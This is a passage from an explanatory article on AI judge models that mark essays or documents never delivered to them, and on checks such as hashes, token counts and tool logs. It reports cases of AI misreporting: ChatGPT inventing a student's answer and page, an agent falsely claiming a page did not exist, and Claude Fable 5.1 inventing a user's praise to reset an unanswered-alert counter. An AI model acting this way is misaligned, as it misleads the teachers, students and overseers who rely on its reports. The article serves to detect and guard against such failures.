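# When a language model scores a document it never received, and how to check that it read the text

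## What does it mean to score a document that never arrived?

A language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce text that fits what comes before it. People now use language models to mark and rank essays, research papers, business reports and the answers of other language models. A model used this way is called a judge model. It usually works from a rubric, which is a list of the things to score, called criteria.

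Sometimes the document never reaches the judge model, because an upload fails or a program leaves a blank where the text should be. The model may then report that the text is missing, or it may return scores for a document it has made up. The second outcome is a silent failure, because no error message appears and the next step runs as usual. A reading check is any test of whether a judge model received and used the text it scored.

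It is easy to see why a teacher would hand grading to an AI. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) describes an instructor with 50 students and a 1,500-word economics essay. Reading each essay once and writing 200 words of feedback on it comes to 85,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. Copeland adds that makers of course software already advertise built-in AI grading. At 1,700 words per essay, 1,000 essays come to 1.7 million words, and few departments would pay someone to go through them all again to check whether the AI's marks make sense.

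### One empty request among a thousand

Suppose that a university department does have 1,000 essays to mark. A short program takes them one at a time, pastes each into a fixed template and sends the result to a judge model. The text that goes to the model is the prompt. In a set-up as simple as this, the prompt is also the model's whole context, meaning everything the model has to go on for one reply: instructions, documents, the results of any tools and earlier messages. For essay number 417 the program finds no text to paste. It sends the template anyway, and the model receives this:

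```
Mark the first-year economics essay below.

Essay question: Should a city charge drivers to enter
its centre at peak hours?

Give a score from 0 to 10 on each criterion:
1. Argument: a clear thesis, defended against objections
2. Evidence: relevant facts and sources
3. Organisation: a sensible order, with clear paragraphs
4. Language: correct and readable prose

Essay:
"""
"""

Return the four scores and one sentence of comment.
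```

The judge model should reply only that there is no essay, and it may well do so. But it may also return scores and a comment, as in this made-up example: argument 7, evidence 6, organisation 8, language 7, and "The essay makes a clear case for charging and deals fairly with the burden on poorer drivers, but it relies on too few sources." Someone who had seen only the essay question and the rubric could have written that comment. The program then adds up the scores and enters 28 out of 40 in a spreadsheet, among the marks for real essays.

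### A false fact, a misreading and an invented essay

Hallucination is the usual word for output in which a language model presents something false or baseless as true. The reply about essay 417 is an example of hallucinated input, a kind of hallucination in which a model treats content as part of its context although nobody supplied it. Several other faults produce output that looks much the same.

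If the essay did arrive, it might argue against charging and mention London's scheme, which began in 2003. A comment from the judge model that dates the scheme to 1993 would be a factual error, which a reader could check in an encyclopedia. A comment that praises the essay's case for charging would be a misreading, which a reader could check against the essay. Neglect is harder to catch, because the model could ignore the essay's best paragraph without writing anything false. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) gives an example of neglect from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024. Asked to list explorers from Spain who had sailed round the globe, the model included Magellan, who was born in Portugal, so it had dropped one of the conditions.

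Essay 417 has no text to compare the comment with. Fact-checking wouldn't help much either, because the comment makes no claim about the world that a checker could find wrong. Hao and colleagues describe a similar case in which GPT-4o was asked to summarise an article but wasn't given it. The summary it returned was factually accurate, so checking the facts would not have revealed that the article was missing.

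In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images rather than texts, with questions such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, but left out the images. The models confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time on average. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model fills in details within a valid epistemic frame. Such a frame is roughly a correct picture of what information the model has and where it came from. A model that makes up a citation in an essay is still inside a valid frame, because the task is real and only a detail is wrong. A model that describes a picture nobody sent has constructed a "false epistemic frame", and it bases the rest of the conversation on that.

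The idea applies fairly well to marking, even if the percentages may not. For essay 417, the false frame is the assumption that there is an essay and that the remarks are about it. Correcting any detail of the comment would leave the rest as unsupported as before. Asadi and colleagues also point out that a reply of this kind can be entirely correct and carefully reasoned. The same is true of a mark. If the student's real essay happens to deserve exactly 28, the mark is right by luck and still carries no information about the essay.

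### Three names that overlap

The literature has no settled name for this behaviour. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, calls it "input hallucination" in its April 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. The card distinguishes input hallucinations, which concern the model's own tools and context, from factual hallucinations, which concern the world. Some of its test prompts lack a piece of context. They contain an unfilled template placeholder, or refer to an attachment that isn't there or an earlier conversation that never took place. The unfilled placeholder closely resembles the case of essay 417. But the term also covers a model that reports the output of a database it has no connection to.

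By September, Anthropic was using the term even more broadly. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, input hallucination includes materially misrepresenting files, tool outputs or a user's earlier messages, so a judge model that badly misread an essay it did receive would count. Anthropic reports that the new model hallucinates inputs significantly less than earlier ones did, but because the definition is wider, that result and the April figures don't measure quite the same thing. The September card also describes a case from internal use in which the hallucinated input was a user's message. Claude Fable 5.1 was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter.

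"Mirage" is the narrowest of the names. Asadi and colleagues use it only for a reply that describes an absent visual input without showing doubt or admitting that the scene is assumed or hypothetical.

Hao and colleagues prefer the term "misinterpretation", which is slightly awkward when there is nothing to interpret. They distinguish it from omission, in which the model neglects part of the query, as in the Magellan example, and they describe both with the same formula. A query q breaks down into a set of requirements and contents, C(q), and the reply y should follow the distribution P(y | C(q)). In practice the model often answers from a different set, Ĉ(q), in which an item is missing or has been replaced. For essay 417, C(q) contains a rubric and an empty space, while Ĉ(q) contains a rubric and an essay.

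Their Response Evaluation task is the published task most similar to the running example. The model has to rate how well a human response answers a query, based on an article, and the researchers remove the query, the article or the response at random. The models often changed the task and rated how well the response summarised the article instead. In a related task, where one of three articles was missing, some replies invented the article without saying so, and others said it was hypothetical before continuing. That disclosure would be important to a teacher who read the reply, but a program that copies only four numbers into a spreadsheet would discard it.

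| What happens | Input hallucination | Mirage | Misinterpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The essay is missing and the model describes one | Yes | No, images only | Yes |
| An X-ray is missing and the model describes one | Yes | Yes | By definition, though the tests use texts |
| The model reports output from a tool it lacks | Yes | No | Outside the tests |
| The model misreads an essay that did arrive | Only in the September 2026 definition | No | Unclear |
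| The model invents an article and calls it hypothetical | Unclear | No | Yes |

The plainer term, "hallucinated input", fits the top three rows. It doesn't cover misreading, which a comparison with the essay can reveal, or the openly hypothetical article, which isn't presented as something the model received.

### An answer the teacher could not find

In *Unknown Error Occurred when uploading PDF*, an undated thread on OpenAI's user forum, a teacher describes asking ChatGPT to mark a student's paper against a memo, apparently the marking guide. ChatGPT gave 6 out of 8 for a question on how educators can promote diversity and inclusion. The teacher could not find the student's answer to that question and asked ChatGPT what the student had written. ChatGPT produced several paragraphs about culturally responsive teaching and inclusive classroom routines, and added that the answer needed more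 elaboration.

The teacher asked for the page number. ChatGPT conceded that it had not accurately found the answer, but in the same reply it placed the answer on page 6 and gave a different text, about inviting people from other cultures into the school and creating safe spaces. It criticised this text too, as relevant but lacking depth. The teacher replied that page 6 contained nothing of the kind and that ChatGPT seemed to be making it up. ChatGPT apologised, said that it could not find the answer in the uploaded document, and promised to look again, but according to the teacher it never followed up.

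This is one user's report, and outsiders cannot inspect the file. The user did upload a file, so although an answer was missing, the document itself may not have been. The student may have skipped the question, or that page may never have reached the model. ChatGPT's final admission is weak evidence because it followed an accusation. The two texts are better evidence, because both were supposed to be the student's response to the same question and they have almost nothing in common. Whatever the file contains, at least one of them was not what the student wrote.

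The case also makes it somewhat harder to distinguish a bad detail from a false frame. The frame was presumably valid for the paper as a whole, but it seems to have been false for the one question that carried the eight marks. When a judge model scores a document part by part, each part has to arrive, and confirming that the file is present doesn't show that every part did.

### Delivered, reproducible, used

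The teacher used simple questions to check whether the model had read the essay. She first asked what the student had written, and the model gave a fluent answer that would have reassured anyone who didn't have the paper at hand. Such checks are unreliable partly because "the model read the essay" can mean three things, and evidence for one may not establish the others.

Saying that a model read an essay can mean that the essay's text was in the context when the model produced its scores. The text may instead have been missing, or only the first two pages may have been there. Even when the full text was present, that doesn't show whether or how the model used it.

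Reading the text can mean being able to reproduce its content, by repeating passages or by answering questions that nobody could answer without it. One direct test is a planted marker, a long random string that someone hides in the essay and asks the model to repeat. The model has almost no chance of guessing the string, so a correct answer also shows that the part of the essay around it was delivered. It doesn't show what the score is based on, because a judge model could repeat a string from the last line and still base its marks on the essay question alone.

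Scoring a document can also mean that the score depended on the text, so that a different essay could have led to a different score. Two tests check this by changing the text. A blank run sends the same scoring request with the document removed, and a swapped run sends it with a different document. Asadi and colleagues suggest the equivalent for images: if a system's replies do not meaningfully shift when the image is gone, the system is not grounding them in the image. They are referring to distributions of replies. A single comparison would be poor evidence, because a middling essay and a blank might both earn 28, and a judge model can give the same essay 27 one day and 29 the next. If P(score | rubric, essay) were no different from P(score | rubric) across many essays, that would count against the judge model.

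Scores can depend on a document to different degrees, and they can depend on it without reflecting good judgement. A judge model that rewarded only length would give different marks in a blank run, so its scores would depend on the essays. A correct mark or a persuasive explanation can't replace the comparison with a blank run. For images, Asadi and colleagues conclude that neither accuracy nor written-out reasoning can verify that a model used the evidence.

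Delivery is the easiest of these to investigate, because it leaves traces outside the model. When the program sent request 417, it pasted in either an essay or an empty string. If it kept a record, a person can check which one without asking the model.

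## Where do documents get lost, and what do files, counts and logs reveal?

A document can get lost at any step on its way to the judge model. In the simplest set-up, a program reads an essay from a disk, pastes it into a template and sends the result to the judge. In many real set-ups, the program may also have to upload a PDF, extract its text, trim the prompt to a length limit or fetch the essay from a link. An agent (a language model that can use tools such as a search engine) may open the file itself and then pass its findings to another agent.

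A fingerprint, or hash, is a code that a program computes from the exact contents of a file. Changing even one comma changes the code, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models process, and an English word averages about one and a third tokens. Providers, the companies that sell access to models, usually return the number of input tokens with each reply.

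| Step | Typical loss | What the model receives | Does anything report an error? | Check outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Empty file, or another student's file | Nothing, or the wrong essay | Sometimes for an empty file, not for a wrong one | File size and hash |
| Text extraction | Scanned PDF with no text layer | An empty string or stray characters | Often not | Page count and characters per page |
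| Template | Placeholder still there, or replaced with nothing | A variable name or a blank | No | Search for placeholders, minimum length |
| Trimming | Missing ending, or missing earlier messages | Part of the text | Depends on the settings | Input tokens against the expected number |
| Fetching a link | Login page instead of the article | "Sign in to continue" | Often not, since the page loads normally | Length and hash of the fetched text |
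| Reading with a tool | Tool error, or the agent never opens the file | An error message, or nothing | In the log, but perhaps not in the answer | Log entry for the opened file |
| Hand-over | A summary or file name replaces the document | The summary or the name | No | Hash of the text before and after |

### From the file to the prompt

Some upload failures are easy to catch. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, a request can hold up to 32 MB and 600 pages, or 100 pages for models with a smaller context, and the PDF can't have a password. A program can check all of this before sending the request. Google's *Document understanding* includes sample code that waits while Google processes a large upload and stops with an error if the file's status becomes "FAILED". Developers who leave out that check won't get the error. Nette's *Images and Documents as Input* describes a library that raises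 an error before sending a file type the chosen provider can't process.

None of these checks catches the wrong file. If the program uploads essay 416 again under the number 417, the file has a sensible size and opens normally, and the judge model marks a different student's essay. The department could catch the mistake by recording each essay's hash when the student submits it and comparing it with the uploaded file's hash.

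Text extraction can fail without raising an error. A scanned essay is a set of images, so the PDF may contain no text to copy, and the extraction software may return an empty string. Dividing the number of characters by the number of pages is a good way to detect this. A typed page usually has well over 1,000 characters, so a five-page essay with 40 characters in total is probably a scan.

Sending the PDF itself to the model can avoid the problem. Anthropic converts each page into an image and supplies it with the extracted text, and OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same procedure for OpenAI models that accept images. The model can then read a scanned page from its image. But what the model receives depends on how the PDF is sent. When developers use Claude through Converse, an interface of Amazon's Bedrock service, the model gets only the extracted text unless they turn on citations.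 Presumably, it could then receive nothing from a scanned essay. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, forwards at most eight of the images that its text-recognition step extracts from a PDF, and only the text if the model doesn't accept images.

Other file types can lose content even when everything works as the provider intended. OpenAI extracts the text of a Word document but not its embedded pictures or charts, so a student who included a supply-and-demand diagram might lose marks for not having one. For spreadsheets, it takes at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary written by a model. OpenAI recommends converting documents with charts to PDF first, but a teacher who doesn't know about the limit won't know to do this.

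*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro with those of experts at The Unjournal, a platform that pays them to evaluate working papers in economics and social science. The researchers had similar reasons for giving the model each PDF directly, since improvised text extraction can mangle tables, figures, equations and layout. They also used a single request per paper, because a multi-stage process can lose material whenever one stage summarises the paper for the next. Their program saved the file's ID, the status of each job and the token counts, so anyone with those records could look for a failed delivery later.

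These reasons are sensible, but the paper reports no comparison of PDFs with extracted text, so we can't tell from it how much the choice changed the ratings. In a side analysis of whether authors had revised their papers, Klotzbücher and colleagues used plain text instead. They cut each version at 60,000 characters, or roughly 10,000 words, and the model saw no figures or tables. They disclosed both limits, and readers can't expect that much disclosure with an ordinary AI-generated score.

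The next place to look is the template. If the program fails to replace the variable, the model receives something like `{{essay}}`, which a search for double braces finds. That search would miss essay 417, because the program replaced the variable with an empty string. Requiring a minimum length for the text between the quotation marks would catch both errors.

### A token count for 1,000 essays

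Suppose that the template with the economics question and the rubric comes to 150 tokens. A 1,500-word essay adds about 2,000 tokens, so the provider should report about 2,150 input tokens. For an essay of w words, the expected number is

expected tokens ≈ 150 + (4/3) × w

The department can compute this number for each essay and look for requests that fall well short of it. In this made-up example, the word counts come from the students' original files:

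| Essay | Words submitted | Expected tokens | Reported tokens | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 416 | 1,500 | 2,150 | 2,190 | The essay arrived |
| 417 | 1,500 | 2,150 | 150 | The essay is missing |
| 418 | 1,800 | 2,550 | 1,350 | About half the essay is missing |
| 419 | 1,500 | 2,150 | 2,140 | Another student's essay arrived |

The token count immediately shows the problem with essay 417. For essay 418, subtracting the template leaves 1,200 tokens, or about 900 words, but the student wrote 1,800. The count does not catch the wrong essay under number 419, because it is about as long as the right one.

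Each request needs its own check, because one missing essay lowers the batch's expected total of 2.15 million tokens by only 2,000. That is less than 0.1%, too small a change to notice in a monthly bill.

The expected number also has to come from somewhere other than the text the program is about to send. Anthropic's *Token counting* describes a service that estimates a request's tokens in advance, including those in PDFs. If the program has already lost the essay, the service will estimate about 150 tokens and the provider will later report about 150, so the counts will match even though the essay is missing. They can also match if the department counts a scanned essay's words with the same software that failed to extract them. A minimum based on the assignment avoids this problem. If students had to write about 1,500 words, any request below 1,000 tokens is worth checking.

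Small losses are harder to detect in this way. The number of tokens per word varies with the model and the vocabulary, so a department might allow a margin of 10%. A missing conclusion of 100 words would lower the count by only about 133 tokens, or 6%, and the essay would pass the check. Comparing the essay text in the saved prompt with the extracted text would show exactly what was missing.

The token count for a PDF depends on the provider. Anthropic gives a typical range of 1,500 to 3,000 text tokens per page, plus tokens for the page's image. It estimates that a three-page PDF on Bedrock uses about 7,000 tokens when sent as text and images but only about 1,000 as text alone, so missing images should be obvious from the count. OpenAI lets developers choose the level of detail for page images, which changes the count, so the department would have to use the same setting for every essay.

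Google's token counts are less helpful. Google gives a figure of 258 tokens per PDF page, so a five-page essay comes to 1,290, as five blank pages presumably would. Gemini 3 models also receive any text embedded in the PDF, but Google doesn't charge for that text and counts the pages as images. The count can therefore confirm that five pages arrived, but it may not show whether any text came with them.

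### When the prompt is too long

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. By default, OpenAI's library for developers returns an error when a prompt exceeds the limit. A developer can instead choose an automatic setting that drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. The request then succeeds, and the model answers from whatever is left.

A single 1,500-word essay would be well under the limit, but a long conversation might exceed it. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that the automatic setting cut anything above about 75,000 tokens down to about 72,000, although the models could take far more. This is only one developer's report, and OpenAI may have changed the behaviour since. If it is accurate, a department that sent the rubric once and then 2,000-token essays in the same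 conversation would reach 75,000 tokens before the fortieth essay. Because the rubric came first, it would be among the first text removed, and the judge model could keep marking without it.

Trimming can also remove the end of a document, as when a program keeps only the first few thousand characters. The program can detect this directly by comparing the document's last sentence with the last sentence of the saved prompt. A marker planted in the last paragraph could also reveal the loss, but only indirectly, through the model's reply.

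### Pages that ChatGPT could not open

Links are harder to check because the user may not control the software that fetches the page. A web server normally returns the code 200 when it serves a page successfully, but it may return the same code for a login page. A program that checks only the code would accept "Sign in to continue" as the student's essay. Checking the length of the text or searching it for the essay's title would help.

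A fetch can also fail when nothing is wrong with the page. In *An Epistemic Failure*, Tow (2026) describes asking ChatGPT in October 2026 to examine 187 documents on his own website and propose questions that would interest visitors. ChatGPT retrieved some pages but repeatedly labeled others inaccessible. It suggested that the site might be blocking crawlers (programs that collect web pages), then shaped its advice around documents it hadn't opened.

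Tow had Claude request all 187 pages. Every page returned status code 200, and every text matched the copy in his collection. His server blocks some crawlers, but it blocks them from every page and allows OpenAI's, so this rule couldn't explain why only certain pages failed. After Tow challenged it several times, ChatGPT found one of the missing documents by another route.

The audit is strong evidence that the pages were available to an ordinary visitor. It can't show what ChatGPT's retrieval system received, and Tow says he couldn't identify the fault. The case differs from essay 417 because ChatGPT reported that it had failed to open some pages. Its mistake was that it attributed the failure to the website and continued with the task. A teacher who received a mark with a note that the student's link was broken might well blame the student.

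Tow also discusses a report that another site operator filed with OpenAI on 14 October 2026. OpenAI's retrieval tool could read one of the operator's pages but failed when the address ended in a tracking tag, although both addresses returned the same 16,662 characters of text with the same hash. For some failures, the operator found no request in the available server logs, but noted that a missing log entry doesn't prove that no request arrived. Settling the matter would require the fetching tool's log, with the address, result and text length for each attempt. The operator had asked OpenAI for such a record.

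A link in an answer is weak evidence that the model opened the page. Tow summarises an August 2026 investigation in which researchers at RESONEO examined about 1,200 ChatGPT answers. In the free instant mode, ChatGPT opened no page for 93% of answers. Across all the answers, its searches returned 61,332 pages, and it opened 759. These were search questions, which a short extract can sometimes answer, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT would skip an essay a teacher asked it to mark.

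### An agent that never opened the page

When an agent chooses which documents to open, the log of its actions can show whether it opened the right one. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) presents a program that scores agents partly from such logs. In the tests, the agent, a model called DeepSeek-V4-Pro, worked with the records of a simulated company. One question was whether anyone had created a page involving an employee named Jamie in Confluence, a program for shared documents, on 2 March 2026. The page existed, but the agent answered that it did not, and gave a fluent, consistent explanation that mentioned a different page and a plausible Zoom meeting. The log showed that the agent had never opened the correct page.

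Flynt then gave the question and the agent's answer to two judge models. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.90, partly because the agent seemed to have gone through everything that happened in Confluence that day, and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Because the answer was wrong, Flynt's program scored it 0.000. The program scored the agent's search 0.273.

The comparison is a little unfair to the judge models, because Flynt gave them neither the log nor the correct answer. They did receive the text they were asked to score, which was the agent's answer. It was the agent that hadn't read its document, and nothing in its answer revealed that. The setup is still realistic. If a department had one agent read the essays and a judge model score the agent's report, the judge couldn't tell from the report whether the agent had read them.

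Checking only whether the agent's answers were right wouldn't have shown whether it had read the documents either. On the 39 questions that tested whether something was absent from the records, Flynt found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.487 on average with no access to any documents and 0.359 when it could search and open them. Solace also notes in the documentation for its agent software that, without a log, an agent that used the right tool can look identical to one that worked out the answer by itself.

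Flynt notes that logs of this kind don't include text that a program put into the prompt beforehand. The program pastes in the 1,000 essays, so a log of opened files would be empty even if everything had worked, and the department would need the saved prompts instead.

A document can also fail to reach the judge model after an agent has done its work properly. According to *Writing judges*, the instructions for the agent-testing tool agent-exam, the judge model sees the agent's final response and usually its earlier steps, but not the contents of files the agent wrote. If an agent saves a 20-page report and replies only that the report is ready, the judge model might score the report from that one sentence. The instructions tell users to check such files with ordinary code.

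### How much can these checks solve?

Checking the prompt before it is sent could arguably solve the whole problem. A program can tell in a fraction of a second whether a prompt contains an essay, and it gets the same result each time. If the program blocks every request that lacks an essay, the judge model can't invent one. This takes less compute than asking a model whether it read the essay, and it is far more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model's attention or on the accuracy of its answer.

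The approach works well when failures are visible. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether language models could find errors in companies' financial statements. It left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the main comparison because 40 of the model's 108 requests had failed. If those 40 requests had gone through without the financial statements, the model might have returned 40 ordinary answers and the run would have looked complete.

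I think the argument is right about essay 417, and any department that marks 1,000 essays with a program should have these checks.

They are less useful in a chat window, where the user sees neither the prompt nor the token count. The teacher on OpenAI's forum could not look up whether page 6 had reached ChatGPT. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, published an essay written by Claude that proposes "ingestion receipts" to show users what a system had read. A receipt would have to come from the software that delivers the file, because a model could invent one.

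Each check covers only its own step. A scanned PDF has a valid hash even if the text extracted from it is empty. Garbled text can have a normal token count. Complete records can show that the right text was in the context, but the model may still have ignored it or relied on something else.

A test by the AI company Seekr gives some evidence of this. Seekr asked two older open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements (Sugue, 2026, *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*). When each model received only the correct statement, Llama answered 95% of the questions correctly and Qwen 92.5%. When Seekr added similar statements from other years alongside the correct one, accuracy fell to 85% for Llama and 87.5% for Qwen. When the system had to search all the statements, accuracy on the questions it answered was 37.1% with Llama and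 30.4% with Qwen. Seekr attributes most of this larger drop to the search selecting the wrong record.

A program could catch many of the search errors by comparing the selected record with the expected one, but it couldn't catch the errors that appeared when the correct statement was already in the context. This is a company's own study, and the numbers are small. With the added statements, Llama gave eight fewer correct answers and Qwen gave four fewer, and a difference of four could easily be chance. Still, a judge model that receives several essays in one request, or an essay beside a model answer, is in a similar position. Sending each essay separately prevents confusion with the other essays, but it doesn't show that the marks depended on the essay the model received.

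## How often do models invent a missing input?

When an essay gets lost and no program notices, the outcome depends on the judge model. Researchers measure how often models invent a missing input by leaving something out on purpose and counting the replies that carry on as if it were there. The share of such replies is the invention rate, which applies only to requests with something missing. If 10 of 1,000 essays go missing and the invention rate is 20%, the spreadsheet will contain about two false marks.

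Published invention rates range from 6% to nearly 100%. The models differ a great deal, but so do the tests.

### Rating a response with one piece missing

The test most like essay marking is part of FAITHQA, a set of 20,068 questions that Hao and colleagues published in 2025. About 15,000 of them are missing a piece. For these, the researchers collected 200 articles from news websites, 50 each on culture, health, history and technology.

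In the Response Evaluation task, the model rates a person's response to a query, based on an article, but one of the three is missing. Each piece has its own label, so the prompt looks much like the one for essay 417. A good reply points out that a piece is missing and either asks for it or declines to rate the response.

The researchers tried seven models on 150 questions from this task. GPT-4o graded the replies. It broke each request down into requirements and decided whether the reply met each one. A mandatory requirement had a weight of 3, an important one 2 and an optional one 1. The score was

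score = 10 × (weight of the requirements met) / (weight of all requirements)

Suppose a request has four mandatory requirements and one important one, for a total weight of 14. A reply that fails one mandatory requirement gets 10 × 11/14, or about 7.9. Hao and colleagues call a reply perfect only if it scores 10.

The table's second column gives the share of perfect replies. The other columns average results over the four topics, using an appendix that breaks them down by missing piece.

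| Model | Perfect replies, main result | Response missing | Article missing | Query missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 48% | 10% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 22% | 57% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 20% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 45% | 20% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 10% | 2% | 3% |

In the main result, even the best model handled the missing input properly less than a third of the time. With 150 questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5 for GPT-4o. The difference between these two models is therefore real, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Mistral 7B could be chance.

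In the appendix, the response that the model has to rate corresponds to a student's essay. Six of the seven models did best when the response was missing, and GPT-4o and the two Claude models then gave a perfect reply about half the time. They did much worse when the article was missing, which is like a teacher forgetting to attach the source text that students had to discuss. A judge model that reliably detects a missing essay might still mark an essay against a source text it never received.

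These appendix figures are less reliable than the main ones. Their caption is for a different task, one that has no response to remove, so the researchers probably swapped two captions. Every rate is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 replies for each combination of topic and missing piece, or 60 for each average in the table. The averages also differ from the main results for most models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 29% in both, but GPT-4o averages 25% here instead of 9%, and Mistral 7B 2% instead of 23%. I would trust the general pattern, that models notice a missing response more often than a missing article, but not the exact numbers.

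### What the other replies did

A model could also lose points for neglecting part of the instructions, even if it invented nothing, so GPT-4o's main result implies an invention rate of at most 91%.

In Response Evaluation, the usual fault was the change of task described earlier. In one of the paper's examples, the query is missing, yet GPT-4o begins by stating that the response addresses the query and ends by praising the response as a clear summary of the article. The praise may be accurate, but the task was not to judge the response as a summary.

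Models invented the missing input outright more often when they had no easy way to do the task without it. In FAITHQA's other two tasks of this kind, the model has to explain how three articles relate, or summarise and compare them, but receives only two. Between 7% and 22% of replies were perfect on the first task, and between 4% and 11% on the second.

Another breakdown in the appendix, apparently for these tasks, gives the share of replies that invented the third article. It was 79% to 95% for six of the models, depending on the topic, and 50% to 84% for Mistral 7B. It is unclear whether these are shares of all replies or only of the faulty ones. The breakdown also doesn't separate out replies that called the article hypothetical.

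The summary task also shows that an average score can hide the problem. GPT-4o's replies averaged 7.60 out of 10, although only 6% were perfect. A reply that summarises two real articles and an invented one meets most of the requirements, so it gets most of the points.

### How far to trust the grading

GPT-4o listed the requirements and graded all the replies, including its own. Hao and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude 3 on 500 examples and got a very similar ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.93, so any bias in GPT-4o's grading towards its own replies was probably small.

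People also graded 1,000 replies, and GPT-4o's scores were close to theirs. But all 1,000 came from tasks in which nothing was missing, such as writing a poem under strict rules, so the comparison doesn't show how well GPT-4o can tell that another model has overlooked a missing input. GPT-4o's grading instructions did remind it to check first whether anything was missing. When it was one of the models under test, it had no such reminder and usually failed to deal with the missing input.

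All seven models were designed in 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. FAITHQA is good evidence that the failure was common in 2024, but we can infer little from it about how often a model would do the same today.

### Anthropic's 500 missing references

For newer models, the best figures on missing text come from Anthropic's system cards. The company uses two sets of 500 prompts. One set contains tasks, such as running code or querying a database, that require a tool the model doesn't have. The model fails if it makes up the tool's output and leads the user to believe the tool ran.

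The other set, called missing references, contains the unfilled placeholders, absent attachments and non-existent conversations mentioned earlier. The model should ask for the missing piece instead of inventing it. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic published in June 2026, gives these results for four models:

| Model | Missing references: no invention | Missing references: invention rate | Unavailable tools: no invention |
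|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94% | 6% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 8% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 9% | 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 18% | 87% |

Anthropic's chart shows the share of replies without an invention, so higher is better. Readers could easily misread the 82%, because lower is better on some of the company's other charts. For a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the June card shows the rate of lying, while the May card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows the rate of honesty. A post on the forum LessWrong, *is claude mythos the most dishonest or does the system card*, points to a chart captioned "Dishonesty rate" in the April card for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview has the highest value, 80.0%, and the post suggests that the chart actually shows honesty.

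The missing-reference results are clearer because the text of the June card ranks Mythos 5 behind the other three models. The ranking also agrees with the May card, which places Opus 4.8 below Mythos Preview and slightly below Opus 4.7. For unavailable tools, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April card, reports that Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything 84.8% of the time, which matches the 85% in the June card.

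These models did far better than those in FAITHQA, but Mythos 5, the newest of the four, did worst. It invented something for about 90 of the 500 prompts, compared with about 45 for Opus 4.8. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could be.

Anthropic links the result to a general tendency in Mythos 5 to attempt an answer instead of declining. That tendency improved its scores on factual questions, where a good guess counts as correct. If the result carries over to marking, a department that switched to Mythos 5 because of those higher scores could have received twice as many invented marks for missing essays.

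The card's overall rate may not apply to scoring prompts with an unfilled template slot. The 500 prompts mix several kinds of missing input, and the card doesn't give a separate rate for unfilled slots. A model might almost always flag a missing attachment and often fail to flag an empty slot, or the reverse. The card also doesn't specify whether any of the prompts involved scoring on a rubric.

Anthropic built the unavailable-tool set from prompts on which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had made up results. The set is therefore useful for comparing later models, but not for estimating how often a model invents tool output in ordinary use. Anthropic doesn't mention selecting the missing-reference prompts this way.

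Anthropic's later figures are harder to interpret. The system cards for Claude Sonnet 5 (30 June 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) report a score for input hallucination from a broad audit, and their sections on honesty don't include the missing-reference test. In the audit, one model plays the users and simulates many of the tools, and another model reads the conversations and scores them for dozens of faults. The audit covered about 2,900 sessions for Sonnet 5 and 4,100 for Mythos 5.1.

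Sonnet 5 invented missing inputs less than Sonnet 4.6 did, and Mythos 5.1 also improved on earlier models. Neither result is a percentage of missing documents, because most of the sessions concern something else. Anthropic warns in the September card that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Mythos 5 scored the conversations in that audit. The improvement is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 would score 85% or 98% on the 500 missing references.

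### Questions about missing images

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) reports a similar test with images. OpenAI took questions about charts from scientific papers, removed the charts and counted how often a model still gave a confident answer. o3 did so 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 9% of the time. A lower number is better here, unlike in Anthropic's chart.

OpenAI released the two models about four months apart, so the behaviour can change quickly. Here it improved, but the next model can also be worse, as Mythos 5 was. A low rate for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor.

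Asadi and colleagues' test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions across 20 categories about images that the researchers don't supply. The average mirage rate is more than 60%.

Asadi and colleagues also added the kind of instructions researchers commonly use to evaluate models. The rate then rose to between 90% and 100% for most models, although the image was still missing.

This is probably the most important result here for anyone who uses a judge model, because a marking template consists largely of evaluation instructions. The template for essay 417 has no option for a missing essay. If such instructions have the same effect when a text is missing, a model that would ask for the attachment in an ordinary chat might return four scores inside a marking program. Phantom-0 tested images rather than texts, so its result is a reason to test the template but doesn't predict the outcome.

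It also means that a model's invention rate depends on the prompt, and changing the prompt can affect the rate more than changing the model.

### Why the rates do not fit on one scale

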